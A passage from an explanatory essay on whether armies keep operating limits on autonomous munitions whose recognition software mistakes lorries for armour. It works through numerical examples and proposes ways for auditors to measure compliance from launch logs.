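One argument for limits is that they can save lives even if an army sometimes breaks them. In the example of the ten-minute flight past two lorries, suppose the model mistakes 40 per cent of lorries for armour. Without a limit, 64 of every 100 flights attack a lorry. If crews launch only over roads without civilian traffic, but break that rule on 5 flights in 100, about 3 flights in 100 attack a lorry.

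Coarse limits are easy to follow, and a crew can only override a software lock deliberately. Commanders also have a selfish reason to comply, since a munition that mistakes lorries for tanks may attack their own supply column.

The pessimists' best answer is that armies will break limits when they are under pressure. Suppose an army launches 10 munitions a week for 48 quiet weeks, then 130 a week during a four-week retreat. It follows the rule about civilian traffic in the quiet weeks but abandons it in the retreat. It has then obeyed the rule in 92 per cent of weeks but for only 48 per cent of launches. The launches that broke the rule took place when the roads were probably full of refugees.

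An army that sets aside a limit on a weapon's use in war has not necessarily broken any rule, because the people who wrote the limit can lawfully change it. The testers, commanders and officials who might object all answer to the same government. A software lock or a signed form makes the decision visible inside the army, but it can't stop a government that fears defeat from lifting the limit.

A limit that makes an army lose battles probably can't be enforced in war, particularly a limit on civilian traffic that no instrument can check. A limit on the camera or the software version hinders the army much less and is more likely to be kept. The antibody tests, the Patriot shootdowns and Maven's failure in Ukraine are too different from one another to establish how often armies keep such limits, and none of them provides a rate.

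Investigators could use launch logs to measure how often units break the limits in war. They would divide the number of launches outside the approved conditions by the total number, separately for quiet weeks and weeks of heavy fighting. If they checked 299 randomly chosen launches from the heavy fighting and found none outside the limits, they could be 95 per cent confident that the true share was below 1 per cent. They would also need the requests for exceptions, because a commander who approves every request in effect removes the limit, even if every launch is authorised.

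Some of this evidence may already exist for air-defence batteries and counter-drone weapons, which have operated under restrictions for years. GAO's auditors could examine it in secret and publish only the rates. To prevent a unit from discarding an unfavourable record, each launcher would have to send a copy to the testers as soon as it had a connection. Auditors would then compare the number of records with the number of munitions missing from stores.
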